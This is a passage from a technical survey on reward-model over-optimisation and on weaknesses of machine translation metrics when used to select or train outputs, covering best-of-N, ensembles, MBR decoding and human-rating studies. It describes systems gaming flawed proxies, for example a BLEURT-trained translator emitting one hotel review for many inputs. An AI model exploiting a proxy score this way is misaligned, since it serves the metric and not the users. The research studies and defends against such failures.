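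Larger proxies did better. Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and β shrank as the proxy grew. More training data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially, whereas training four times on the same ones brought no improvement.

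Gao and colleagues compared generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same N for both, so the larger one did not exploit the proxy noticeably sooner. The larger generator gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with. A comparison of only two generators is weak evidence about much larger ones.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models and measured the effect of training data more precisely. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, and recorded the gold gain at the best N. This gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

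This growth is very slow, because √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 as M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, the researchers could not tell from the data whether growth followed this form or plain log M, but they could clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The pattern also held when they added random disagreement to the labels, reversing about a third of them.

To explain the pattern, Aouad and colleagues modelled gold rewards as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. They proved that no method of selection can gain more than

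σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first term in the brackets limits how hard the program searches, and the second limits how much the comparisons can tell it. Once K exceeds the second term, a wider search can't raise this limit. For best-of-N selection, K is roughly log N − 1, so in this model the useful pool size grows about in proportion to the number of comparisons. Real rewards were less tidy. The gold scores for four prompts that the researchers examined all had longer tails on the low side than a bell curve has.

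The researchers always used the best value of N, so their law describes what selection can achieve when someone has tuned N using gold scores. A developer without gold scores would have to guess how large to make N.

### Maths, code and newer reward models

An answer key is a more trustworthy gold evaluator than a reward model, because it doesn't share a language model's biases. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used one in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, a year before the experiments by Gao and colleagues. They released GSM8K, which contains 8,500 school-level math problems, and trained a language model to write solutions. The model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict these labels.

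With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy on new problems rose until the number of candidates reached about 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that larger pools contain more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. They used 100 candidates in most tests because this captured most of the benefit with modest computation. Selection was still very valuable. When they trained on the full data set, the 6-billion-parameter generator with its verifier slightly outperformed a single answer from a 175-billion-parameter model.

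They also chose the final answer by a vote among the highest-ranked solutions. This worked best with the top three to five of 100 candidates, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. Under voting, a wrong solution with an inflated score wins only if others near the top reach the same wrong answer.

Both experiments used models that are now very old, but some newer reward models show the same pattern. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 answer GSM8K problems and used several small reward models to select from up to 512 answers. As the number of answers (N) grew, accuracy rose and then fell with every reward model, including two from 2025 with about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. With OASST, the best of these reward models, accuracy fell from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% at N = 512. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on the harder problems of MATH-500,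 and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks.

In one example, a math problem says that Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. It asks for the difference between Raymond's and David's amounts, which is 100 pounds. The reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was long and orderly, but it took half of David's amount instead of Sarah's and arrived at 50. It also ignored the instruction to put the result on a final line in a fixed format, so some of the measured decline may come from badly formatted answers, especially on the two harder sets, where accuracy was low even at the peak.

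Gui and colleagues tested somewhat larger reward models, using four of them to score 256 answers per problem from a 7-billion-parameter model. When the reward models saw the question and answer in the usual way, none produced a statistically supported decline of this kind on the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K or MATH-500. But on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, several reward models made the results worse with 32 or fewer candidates.

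| Task | Reward model | Largest N tested | Best N | Accuracy lost by the largest N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH-500) | Skywork Qwen3-4B | 256 | 256 | none |
| Maths (MATH-500) | Tulu-3 8B | 256 | 64 | 0.5 points, within the margin of error |
| Code (MBPP+) | Eurus-RM-7B | 32 | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Code (MBPP+) | Nemotron-340B | 32 | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Code (MBPP+) | Starling-7B | 32 | 1 | 16.5 points |
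| Code (MBPP+) | InternLM2-7B | 32 | 1 | 17.1 points |

A best N of 1 means the developer should not have used the reward model to select outputs. Nemotron-340B is by far the largest model in the table, so size alone did not prevent the failure.

The two sets of maths results are compatible. Yu and colleagues saw declines with the small versions of the Skywork reward model, while Gui and colleagues saw none with a 4-billion-parameter version. This fits the earlier finding that larger proxies are more robust. But the two teams used different generators and different limits on N, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

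Even the layout of the reward model's input may contribute to a decline. When Gui and colleagues gave the Tulu-3 reward model only the answers to the MATH-500 problems, without the questions, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had dropped by 6 points at N = 256. There was no clear decline when they masked the questions but kept the normal chat layout, so the unfamiliar layout was probably part of the problem. A developer should therefore check that the selecting metric receives its input exactly as it did in training.

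In these experiments the best N ranged from 1 to at least 256, depending on the task and the reward model, so there is no typical N at which selection begins to do harm. An experiment on mathematics alone would not have revealed the harm on code.

### Combining several reward models

If one reward model overrates an answer, others may not. Coste and colleagues tested whether an ensemble of five proxies could prevent over-optimisation, using three rules to combine their scores:

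- **Mean:** take the average of the scores.
- **Worst case:** take the lowest score.
- **Uncertainty-weighted:** take the average and subtract λ times the variance of the scores, so that disagreement lowers the result. The number λ sets the size of the penalty.

The invented example below uses three reward models and λ = 0.5. Bold marks the highest combined score among the first three answers.

| Answer | Scores from the three models | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
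|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2 | 2.00 | **1.80** | 1.99 |
| Better, but underrated by one model | 3.4, 3.0, 1.6 | 2.67 | 1.60 | **2.37** |
| Poor, but overrated by one model | 6.5, 0.8, 1.1 | **2.80** | 0.80 | −0.63 |
| Poor, but overrated by all three | 3.1, 2.9, 3.3 | 3.10 | 2.90 | 3.09 |

Among the first three answers, the mean picks the poor one, because one very high score outweighs two low ones. The worst-case rule avoids the poor answer but also rejects the best one, because one model gives it a low score. The uncertainty-weighted rule picks the best answer, though a larger λ would have made it as cautious as the worst-case rule. If the fourth answer is included, it wins under all three rules.

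These calculations assume that the models' scores are on a common scale, but one reward model's scores may all be ten points lower than another's. That doesn't change which answer has the highest mean, but the worst-case rule would then almost always use the low-scoring model's score. Developers have to align the scales before combining the scores.

In the main experiment by Coste and colleagues, each proxy had 44 million parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion. All five proxies started from the same pretrained language model and learned from the same data. They differed only in the random starting values of the layer that outputs the score and in the order of the training examples. Because human raters often disagree, the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the gold model's labels reversed.

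Without label noise, none of the three rules showed over-optimisation up to N = 12,500, and the final gold score was up to about 30% higher than the average result of using one proxy. With label noise, the improvement reached about 75%, but selecting by the mean now led to over-optimisation, while the other two rules still showed none. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules also helped with proxies of 1.3 billion parameters, about as large as the generator. Adding a fourth ensemble member made a noticeable difference, but adding a fifth helped little.

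Those percentages compare results at N = 12,500, where a single proxy may already be well past its peak. The ensemble would have a smaller advantage over a single proxy stopped at its best N. The more useful result is that the two cautious rules needed no stopping point within the range tested.

The label noise was also easier to handle than human error can be, because the researchers reversed labels at random and the mistakes didn't consistently favour any kind of answer. Human raters can share a preference, such as one for long or confident answers, and every proxy trained on their judgements would tend to learn it.

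*Helping or Herding?* (2023), by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, tested two kinds of ensemble on preferences from human annotators. In one, the members differ only in their fine-tuning, the final training on preferences. In the other, the members also come from separate pretraining runs, in which a language model first learns from large amounts of text. The ensembles with separately pretrained members gave better results. This makes sense because models that start from the same pretrained network represent text in much the same way, and fine-tuning them with different random seeds changes those representations little.

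Even so, Eisenstein and colleagues found several real cases of over-optimisation that neither kind of ensemble prevented, because the members made similar errors. These cases, which correspond to the last row of the table, matter more than the complete success in the synthetic experiment because a developer who trains on human preferences faces the same conditions. Separate pretraining also takes a lot of compute. Coste and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method needs little compute, since it only fine-tunes several copies of one model, but those copies have a common source of errors.

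A single reward model can also provide an estimate of uncertainty. Yu and colleagues trained a small network on typical answers from the generator to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of each answer. The network's error is larger for unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of that error from each answer's reward before selecting. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy at N = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%.

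On BigBench-Hard, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 from 1.7% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer raised it to 22.1%. The reward model was evidently making selection worse on this benchmark, and much of the penalty's benefit came from avoiding the reward model's choices. The penalty can't detect errors that the generator makes often, because they look familiar.

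### Errors in the gold model itself

A gold model is also a learned score, so it can make errors too. Gao and colleagues give an example with the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten candidates, the proxy selected the correct answer, "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 candidates, the proxy selected a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes and the damage that water causes in them. The gold model scored this wrong answer at 0.55, higher than the sponge, so it counts as an improvement in the average over prompts.

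The gold model and the proxy can also make the same errors, as COMET-22 and CometKiwi may. The measured decline is then too small or begins too late. This risk is greatest when the two models are closely related. Gao and colleagues built both from GPT-3 models, and they warn that correlation between reward models could keep their results from applying in real settings. Aouad and colleagues took their gold model and proxies from different families, Llama and Qwen, which should reduce the shared errors. Models from different companies may still make similar errors because they were trained on similar text.

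Answer keys remove this problem only for final answers. Cobbe and colleagues label a solution correct if it reaches the correct number, and they note that some of these solutions use faulty reasoning.

The gold-model experiments also make the proxy's task easier than it would be in ordinary use, because Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues all trained their proxies on answers from the kind of generator that later supplied the candidates. Developers now use CometKiwi, by contrast, to choose among the outputs of systems much newer than those in its training data, which may contain few examples of the newer systems' errors.

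## What the metrics fail to notice

Researchers find errors that a translation metric misses by searching for outputs that it scores too highly, or by altering a text in a known way and checking whether the score changes. Both methods cost far less than having professionals rate thousands of candidates, because the researcher already knows which error to look for.

### Wrong numbers and names

In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used selection to find errors that metrics miss. They drew 100 samples per sentence from their own German–English and English–German systems, then used MBR decoding with several metrics to select translations from the same pool. If the translations selected with one metric contain more wrong numbers than those selected with another, the first metric is probably less sensitive to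 wrong numbers.

In one source sentence, a musician called Green left a band in 1970. With chrF++, a variant of chrF, MBR decoding chose a translation with the right year, but with COMET it chose one in which Green left in 1980. Another translation chosen with COMET misspelled the name of Algeria's president. In several such cases, most of the 100 samples had the correct number or name.

The researchers then checked the numbers in about 2,000 news sentences. A program flagged every mismatch with the source, and they reviewed the flags by hand because some mismatches, such as "3 pm" for "15:00", are not errors.

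| Metric used for MBR decoding | Numbers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% |
| chrF++ | 4.6% |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% |

Beam search, which looks for a highly probable translation without using a metric, matched the source's numbers better than every other method tested, including selecting from samples with COMET.

The figure for the 2021 version of COMET overstates how insensitive it is to wrong numbers. When Amrhein and Sennrich replaced the pseudo-references with human translations, its score for matching numbers rose from 82 to 91 (out of 100) for translation into English, and from 77 to 86 for translation into German. Much of the problem therefore came from comparing candidates with flawed machine output, which COMET was never trained to do. The 2020 version's scores hardly changed.

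To measure sensitivity, the researchers edited a correct translation and recorded how far its average score against the 100 samples fell. Changing one digit of a number lowered the score by 0.024 in English and 0.011 in German. Changing one letter of an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.270 and 0.180, although a reader can recover the intended word from a typo but not the correct year from a wrong one. The score of a second, equally valid human translation differed from that of the first by an average of 0.111, in either direction. A wrong digit therefore affects the score less than ordinary variation in wording does, so a candidate with the wrong year can be selected because of its phrasing.

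An earlier test found that COMET usually ranked a correct human translation above one with swapped numbers. Amrhein and Sennrich reply that a real candidate pool seldom contains both a perfect translation and a copy of it with one error. The candidates differ in many ways at once, so selection depends on how heavily the metric weighs each difference.

Training the metric on more such errors made it much more sensitive to them but only slightly improved the numbers in the translations it chose. Amrhein and Sennrich took rated translations, damaged a number or a name in each, lowered the rating by a fixed penalty, and added about 61,000 of these to COMET's 640,000 training examples. With the largest penalty, the average drop in COMET's score for a damaged number rose from 0.037 to 0.393, slightly more than the drop for a damaged noun. When the retrained metric chose translations, the score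 for matching numbers rose from 90.3 to 92.7 into English and from 89.1 to 90.2 into German. Choosing with BLEU still gave higher scores in both directions, and adding more artificial errors did not help. They suspect that the pretrained language model inside COMET represents different numbers so similarly that later training can't easily separate them.

The retraining also left COMET's agreement with human rankings of translation systems almost unchanged, even though its sensitivity to wrong numbers had grown about tenfold. The correlation differed by an average of 0.006 over 18 language pairs. This agreement is the usual measure of a metric's quality, so a developer who relies on it to choose a metric for selecting outputs learns very little about which errors the metric misses.

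*Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) analyses a further weakness in rankings of metrics. Human penalties combine errors of meaning with errors of fluency. If the translation systems being compared differ mostly in fluency, the metrics most sensitive to fluency agree best with the human ranking. The balance between meaning and fluency varies a good deal between years and language pairs, so a metric can rank first in one comparison and still be poor at detecting changes of meaning.

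### Sentences that score well against anything

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) found much stranger failures, but only after fine-tuning translation systems to score higher on a metric. They did this for each of six metrics, using a method called minimum risk training.

With BLEURT as the score for English–German, the system's BLEURT score rose by 15% while its BLEU score fell to zero. The system had learned to output the same German hotel review, which praises the location and the helpful staff, for 689 of 3,003 test sentences, and a version that differs by one capital letter for another 386. BLEURT doesn't use the source sentence, and it scored the hotel review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.83 when the reference was a wish for everlasting sunshine.

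Training the German–English system with BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns it, made the system repeat "Mallorca!" over and over. Training with BLEU, COMET and two other metrics caused no such collapse. Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the translation system's training data, which contain many similar reviews, and suspect that BLEURT's training data are imbalanced in the same way.

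These sentences would almost never come up in selection, because a system translating a news report has practically no chance of sampling a hotel review. The result is a warning for developers who train a generator against a metric, but it is weak evidence about the risk of selection alone.

During training, metrics built on the same pretrained language model tended to rise and fall together, as BLEURT did with BERTScore and COMET did with UniTE. This matters when choosing which metrics to combine because such pairs may share errors, although two metrics will also move together when both are right.

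Scores based on probability may still have a related weakness. *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025), a set of stress tests for metrics, included Japanese–Chinese output from a system that had barely begun training. The text was almost entirely nonsense, but UvA-MT, a 2025 metric that uses the average probability a language model gives to each token, rated it about as highly as the strong systems in that year's competition. Such early output is very repetitive, and language models predict repetition easily, which may explain both this result and "Mallorca!". CometKiwi and MetricX-25 also had some trouble ordering the worst systems.

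### A preference for shorter text

Length alone shouldn't affect a translation's score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this for QE metrics in *Penalizing Length*. They took human translations that professionals had corrected, in ten languages, and lengthened the text one segment at a time, up to the first five segments of each document. All six metrics scored the five-segment texts lower than the single segments. On a scale where a minor error takes off 4 points and a major one 20, CometKiwi's score fell by 1.5 to 5.6 points depending on the language, and MetricX-24's by 4 to 8. For one language model prompted as a judge, the drop reached 13.5. Zhang and colleagues consider these drops too large to be explained by small errors that the professionals missed, though longer texts do have more room for such errors.

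This penalty matters less when choosing among translations of the same source, because a deduction that all candidates share doesn't change which one wins. It would mislead someone who compares scores across different texts or discards training data below a fixed score.

Their other experiment more closely resembles selection. They had a language model rephrase translations of whole passages and kept 1,759 pairs in which two professional translators independently judged the shorter and longer versions equally good. An unbiased metric would give the shorter version the better score half the time.

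| QE metric | Shorter version wins, from English | Shorter version wins, into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3 8B as judge | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 40.6% | 42.2% |

Averaged over ten languages, the trained metrics are slightly biased towards shorter text, and Gemini is biased towards longer text. Results for individual language pairs vary much more. From Japanese into English, CometKiwi gave the shorter version the better score in 76% of 70 comparisons.

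Selection from many candidates amplifies such a bias. Suppose that half of a pool of 128 equally good candidates are short and half are long, and that scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. If the short candidate scores higher in 55% of short-long pairs, a short candidate will have the top score in about 61% of such pools. If it scores higher in 76% of pairs, a short candidate will have the top score in more than 90% of pools. This does users no harm when the shorter translation is as good, but it could harm them when a translation is short because something is missing. The experiment did not include any translations of that kind.

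Zhang and colleagues trace MetricX-24's penalty on long passages to its training data, in which long translations without errors are rare. Larger versions of the metric were no less biased, which is consistent with this explanation. They then trained a version to predict errors per unit of length and multiplied the result by the length. This reduced the penalty on passages of more than three segments and kept agreement with human ratings within 1.5 points of the original. They report no test of this version on the pairs of shorter and longer candidates. Because it multiplies by length, a longer candidate with the same predicted error rate would get a larger penalty, so the correction may do little for selection.

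Giving the metrics a reference translation also reduced the bias, probably because the reference indicates how long a good translation should be. Some bias remained, however, and no reference is available when selecting outputs.

### Empty, copied and wrong-language output

*Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* tests how CometKiwi scores empty translations, which any rater would reject. An empty line scored 0.32 on average for English–German and 0.54 for German–English, where real translations from an online system scored about 0.80. Under the rating guidelines behind much of CometKiwi's training data, an empty translation should score zero. For German–English, 8 of the online system's 550 translations scored lower than an empty line would have for the same sentence. In seven other language pairs, this happened in fewer than 0.4% of cases. An empty candidate is selected only if it outscores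 every other candidate in the pool, so this should rarely happen.

Output in the wrong language is a subtler problem, since CometKiwi's input does not include the intended language. Even COMET-22, which uses a reference translation, gave Ukrainian text 0.80 when the task was to translate into Russian, compared with 0.85 for the Russian translation and 0.46 for a fluent but unrelated Russian sentence. Knowles and colleagues compared metric scores for English text and for a mixture of English and Chinese when the task was to translate into Chinese. CometKiwi scored the pure English higher in 17 of 18 cases, and MetricX-25 did so in 16. A prompted language model called mr7.2.1 scored the mixture higher every time.

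Both faults are easy to fix. *Pitfalls and Outlooks* recommends giving zero to every empty output and to every output that a language identification program assigns to the wrong language. These programs can make mistakes. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, found that theirs often labelled Serbian in Latin script as Croatian or Bosnian. For closely related languages, developers should therefore check which outputs the program rejects.

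Kocmi and colleagues also tested whether a metric would give a high score to an output that simply repeats the source. Many had feared that this might happen with a metric that rewards similarity of meaning without information about the target language. The XL version of CometKiwi gave untranslated source text a score of 0.23 and the human references 0.55. When they replaced the first quarter of a reference with source text, the score fell to 0.46, the same score as when they deleted that quarter. With half the reference replaced, it fell to 0.38.

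On average, the metric scores copied text much like missing text, so this blind spot did not appear. This may be because a copy can be detected from the two inputs being in the same language, whereas nothing in the input shows that a Ukrainian output should have been Russian. The metric may still misjudge individual cases. Kocmi and colleagues saw examples in which some metrics seemed to reward copying, but found no consistent pattern.

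Computational shortcuts can also make a sound metric unreliable, and they are tempting when each sentence has hundreds of candidates. *Pitfalls and Outlooks* reports that storing COMET-22's numbers with 16 bits instead of 32 made no meaningful difference. With 8 bits, the average English–German score rose from 0.822 to 0.852, but the metric became much worse at choosing translations, as its rank correlation with human ratings fell from 0.274 to 0.109.

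### Telling good from very good

Strong translation systems rarely produce empty lines or text in the wrong language, so selection has to find the best of mostly decent candidates. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) examines translations with no errors or only minor ones. Metrics were poor at distinguishing translations of the same source, especially when all of them were good. Standard evaluations can hide this weakness because they also credit metrics for correctly ranking translations of different sentences, which doesn't help in choosing among candidates for the same sentence.

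Quality estimation (QE) metrics, which don't use a reference translation, did nearly as well as reference-based ones, so the lack of a reference isn't the main obstacle. The metrics also tended to underrate good translations and overrate flawed ones. Compressing the scores in this way would not by itself change which candidate wins, but it narrows the gaps between candidates, so smaller random errors can change the winner.

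In the bell-curve model, the gain from selecting among 16 candidates is 1.25 units when their quality varies as much as the metric's error. If quality varies only half as much as the error, the gain falls to 0.40, and only a fifth of the winner's advantage in score reflects better quality. A better generator with more uniform candidates therefore gains less from selection by the same metric.

Disagreement between metrics suggests that their errors on individual texts are large. For each paragraph in the WMT25 test set, Kocmi and colleagues sorted the competing translations into ten groups by their scores on each of five metrics. For 24% of translations, the groups assigned by different metrics were at least six places apart. At least one metric must have been badly wrong in those cases, though the comparison can't show which.

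### Is a QE metric a generator in disguise?

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* that the problem is more fundamental than any particular kind of error. A translation system scores every possible translation of a source, usually by its probability, and searches for the one with the highest score. A QE metric also scores every possible translation, so adding a search procedure, such as best-of-N selection, turns the metric into a translation system.

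If this is right, the translation that a reference-free metric scores highest can still be bad. Other systems score well if their output resembles that translation, and a better translation scores lower because it differs. The argument doesn't apply to reference-based metrics because they also use a human translation, which no generator has.

Prism-src scores a translation by its probability under a translation model, so it can score that model's mistakes above correct translations. For example, the German word *Kater* means both "tomcat" and "hangover". For a sentence about a man who isn't ill but badly hungover, the model's top translation says he has a powerful cat. Prism-src scored this translation at −0.4 and the correct human translation at −1.6, where higher is better.

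Deutsch and colleagues tested the argument on translation systems from a 2019 competition. They used COMET-QE, an earlier reference-free version of COMET, to choose among the outputs of one strong German–English system. The chosen translations had an average COMET-QE score of 0.478, compared with 0.347 for the best competition entry. Measured by reference-based metrics, translations and summaries optimised this way were often only average or worse. Human ratings would have been better evidence, but a fair comparison required rating all the other systems' outputs again, which was too expensive.

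Deutsch and colleagues also used the translations each metric scored highest as pseudo-references and measured how similar each system's output was to them. These similarities correlated with the metric's scores at 0.95 for Prism-src and 0.92 for COMET-QE. They conclude that evaluating systems with a QE metric is roughly equivalent to comparing their output with another machine's output.

The formal part of the argument applies equally to a professional translator who rates translations from the source alone, since the translator also assigns a number to each pair of source and translation. By that reasoning the translator is also a generator, but their top-rated translation would be excellent, and it would be good for other translations to resemble it. Whether a metric's top-rated translations are good therefore depends on what the metric has learned, which only evidence can show, not the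 formal argument.

The high correlations don't establish bias either. If the translations a metric scores highest are mostly good, good systems will produce output more like them than bad systems do, and the correlation will be high without any bias. Evidence of bias would have to show that systems with output like those translations score higher than they deserve. Sweta Agrawal and colleagues looked for this with Prism-src in 2021 and didn't find it. Deutsch and colleagues answer that the bias exists and that the earlier study merely found no harm to the ranking of systems. That is a considerable concession, since harm to rankings was the main worry.

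The objection is also weaker for metrics trained on human ratings. Prism-src ranked human translations below the output of many systems, but COMET-QE did so less often. Deutsch and colleagues suggest that this is because COMET-QE learned from ratings that included human translations. CometKiwi and MetricX also learn from human ratings, whereas UvA-MT is closer to Prism-src because it uses probabilities.

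### Why a probe can't give the rate

A probe shows that a flawed candidate can outscore a correct one. How often this happens in practice also depends on how often the generator makes the error. An error that occurs in 5% of samples will appear in nearly every pool of 100 candidates. If a better system makes the same error in 0.1% of samples, only about 10% of pools will contain it, so the metric will have far fewer chances to select it.

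The 7.2% of wrong numbers in Amrhein and Sennrich's experiment is a real rate, since their candidates came from a real system. But it applies to a small system from 2022 and to unrestricted sampling, which produces more odd candidates than beam search does. They tested only COMET, on German and English, and did not test QE reranking. Most other probes don't yield a rate even for their own setting, because the researchers wrote or damaged the text. Real systems' errors may be easier or harder to detect than a randomly changed digit.

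Probes also cover only the errors that someone thought to look for. While reading translations selected with COMET, Amrhein and Sennrich noticed meaningless German compounds and statements whose meaning had been reversed, but they counted neither. Measuring how often errors of all kinds survive selection requires raters to read the selected translations and mark every error.

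## Human ratings of selected translations

Professional raters can compare the translation a metric selected with the one the system would have produced without selection. In older studies the unselected translation usually comes from beam search, and in newer ones from greedy decoding or a single random sample.

### Early gains from MBR decoding

In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) ran one of the first large tests of MBR decoding with learned metrics. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence from systems translating between English and German, then used MBR decoding to choose a translation with each of several metrics. Nine professional translators marked the errors under the MQM protocol. Lower penalties in the table are better. YiSi compares the meanings of words in context but is not trained on human ratings, and the two BLEURT rows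 are successive versions of that metric.

| Method | English–German penalty | German–English penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.03 | 0.35 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.86 | 0.32 |
| MBR with chrF | 2.14 | 0.38 |
| MBR with YiSi | 2.45 | 0.31 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.1 | 1.57 | 0.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT 0.2 | 1.66 | 0.27 |
| Human translation | 0.39 | 0.45 |

For English–German, translations chosen with either version of BLEURT were rated significantly better than beam search output, and the better version cut the penalty by 23%. The other metrics brought no significant gain, and two of them did worse than beam search. For German–English, no improvement was significant. Beam search was already so good there that raters marked fewer errors in its output than in the human translation, which contained some critical mistakes.

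For English–German, selection improved both how the translations read and how faithful they were. With BLEURT 0.2, major errors fell from 151 to 98 for terminology that didn't suit the context, from 66 to 46 for awkward style, from 70 to 58 for mistranslation, and from 18 to 7 for omission.

*Epsilon Sampling Rocks* (Freitag, Ghorbani and Fernandes, 2023) extended the test to four language pairs, with new systems and 1,024 samples per sentence. MBR decoding with BLEURT beat beam search in every pair, with every sampling method tested. With the best sampling method, the penalty fell by 16% to 25%. The largest drop in points was for English–Chinese, from 4.77 to 3.61.

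The researchers also tried a higher temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely and so fills the pool with more unusual translations. The BLEURT score of the selected translations rose in three of the four language pairs, but raters found more errors in all four. For English–Chinese, the penalty rose from 3.61 to 4.40, which is still better than beam search's 4.77. The researchers suspect that the wider pool gave selection more chances to exploit BLEURT's weaknesses.

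The penalties in the two studies are on the same scale but can't be compared directly. Both groups of raters marked the same German–English human translations, but they gave an average penalty of 0.45 in the first study and 1.26 in the second.

### Selection by one QE metric did worse than no selection

In the 2021 study, Freitag and colleagues also tested QE reranking, a simpler method that keeps the candidate a QE metric scores highest. They used the same English–German pool, and three professional translators rated the outputs from 0 to 6. Beam search got 4.47 and MBR decoding with BLEURT got 4.67. Reranking got 4.05 with the 2020 version of COMET-QE and only 3.44 with the 2021 version, although these were the best QE metrics of their years.

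Some of the chosen translations contained crucial errors or were unrelated to the source. Freitag and colleagues point out that their pool consisted of unrestricted samples, some of them very bad. MBR decoding gives these outliers low scores, but QE reranking has no such safeguard.

If bad samples were the whole explanation, a cleaner pool would solve the problem. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, by Patrick Fernandes and colleagues, provides a test, because its candidates came from more cautious methods. For two large systems, the researchers sampled only from the most probable tokens at each step. For two small systems, trained on little more than 200,000 sentence pairs each, they used the candidates that beam search had found. They compared four ways of choosing with the ordinary beam search output:

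- **QE reranking** keeps the candidate with the best COMET-QE score.
- **Tuned reranking** adds up the scores of four QE metrics, including COMET-QE, and the candidate's log-probability under the translation system. Each has its own weight, chosen to give the best COMET score on a separate set of sentences with references.
- **MBR decoding** uses COMET as its comparison metric.
- **The two-stage method** shortens the list by tuned reranking, then applies MBR decoding to what is left.

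Professional translators rated translations of 300 sentences per language pair from 1 (no overlap in meaning) to 5 (perfect). They saw all the translations of a sentence side by side, in random order. An asterisk marks results significantly better than beam search.

| Method | English–German, large | English–Russian, large | English–German, small | English–French, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
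| QE reranking | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| Tuned reranking | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90* | 4.05* |
| MBR decoding | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79* | 4.05* |
| Two-stage method | 4.30 | 3.72* | 3.83* | 4.09* |
| Human translation | 4.51 | 4.07 | 4.38 | 4.00 |

The translators rated QE reranking below beam search in all four columns, though the difference is negligible for the small English–German system. A cleaner pool was therefore not enough to raise its ratings above those of beam search. COMET scores, which are computed using a reference translation, were higher for QE reranking than for beam search in all four columns. For English–Russian, QE reranking and MBR decoding had nearly the same COMET score (0.621 and 0.624), but the translators rated them 3.25 and 3.66.

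A second evaluation of the two large systems, with error marking, shows what went wrong for English–Russian. Fernandes and colleagues used a version of MQM with a third severity, critical, for the worst errors. Beam search made 49 critical errors and QE reranking made 80. Major errors rose only slightly, from 239 to 254, and minor ones fell from 17 to 13. The metric's failures were mostly a limited number of very serious mistakes, much as in the blind-spot model.

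Tuned reranking made 45 critical and 141 major errors on the same sentences. It improved the translations a lot, even though one of its five components was the metric that made them worse when used alone. The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the three other metrics and how much from the log-probability, which lowers the score of candidates to which the translation system assigns low probability. For English–German, tuned reranking made fewer errors in grammatical register, such as using the wrong form of "you", but chose the wrong word more often.

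The two studies seem to disagree about weak translation systems. In the table above, the small systems gained most from selection. But when Freitag and colleagues tested a smaller system, with 93 million parameters, MBR decoding with BLEURT lowered its human rating from 4.31 to 3.55, even though the BLEURT score went up. The most likely reason is that the candidate pools differed. Unrestricted samples from a weak system contain a lot of nonsense, which serves as both candidates and pseudo-references, whereas beam search returns only fairly probable translations. A weak system has more room to improve, but the pool has to contain better translations without too many errors that the metric scores highly.

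### No reliable gain over a fluent baseline

By 2024 researchers were trying to improve the output of general language models. Kovacs and colleagues sampled 128 translations per source segment from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and compared greedy decoding with selection by many metrics. They used some metrics for QE reranking and others for MBR decoding. Professional raters marked errors under MQM in 400 segments for each of six language pairs.

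No single metric generally selected translations that human raters scored higher than greedy output. In some language pairs, raters scored the translations selected by several metrics significantly lower than greedy output, although other neural metrics scored them higher. Automatic evaluation would therefore have shown an improvement where raters found a decline, even with a metric that was not used for selection.

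The failure to find a general gain is weaker evidence than the significant losses. Suppose the difference in penalty between two translations of the same segment has a standard deviation of 4 points, which is plausible when one major error adds 5 points. With 400 segments, the standard error of the average difference is 0.2 points. A real gain of 0.3 points in one language pair would matter to users but would usually not be statistically significant, so the study could have missed modest gains from single metrics in individual pairs.

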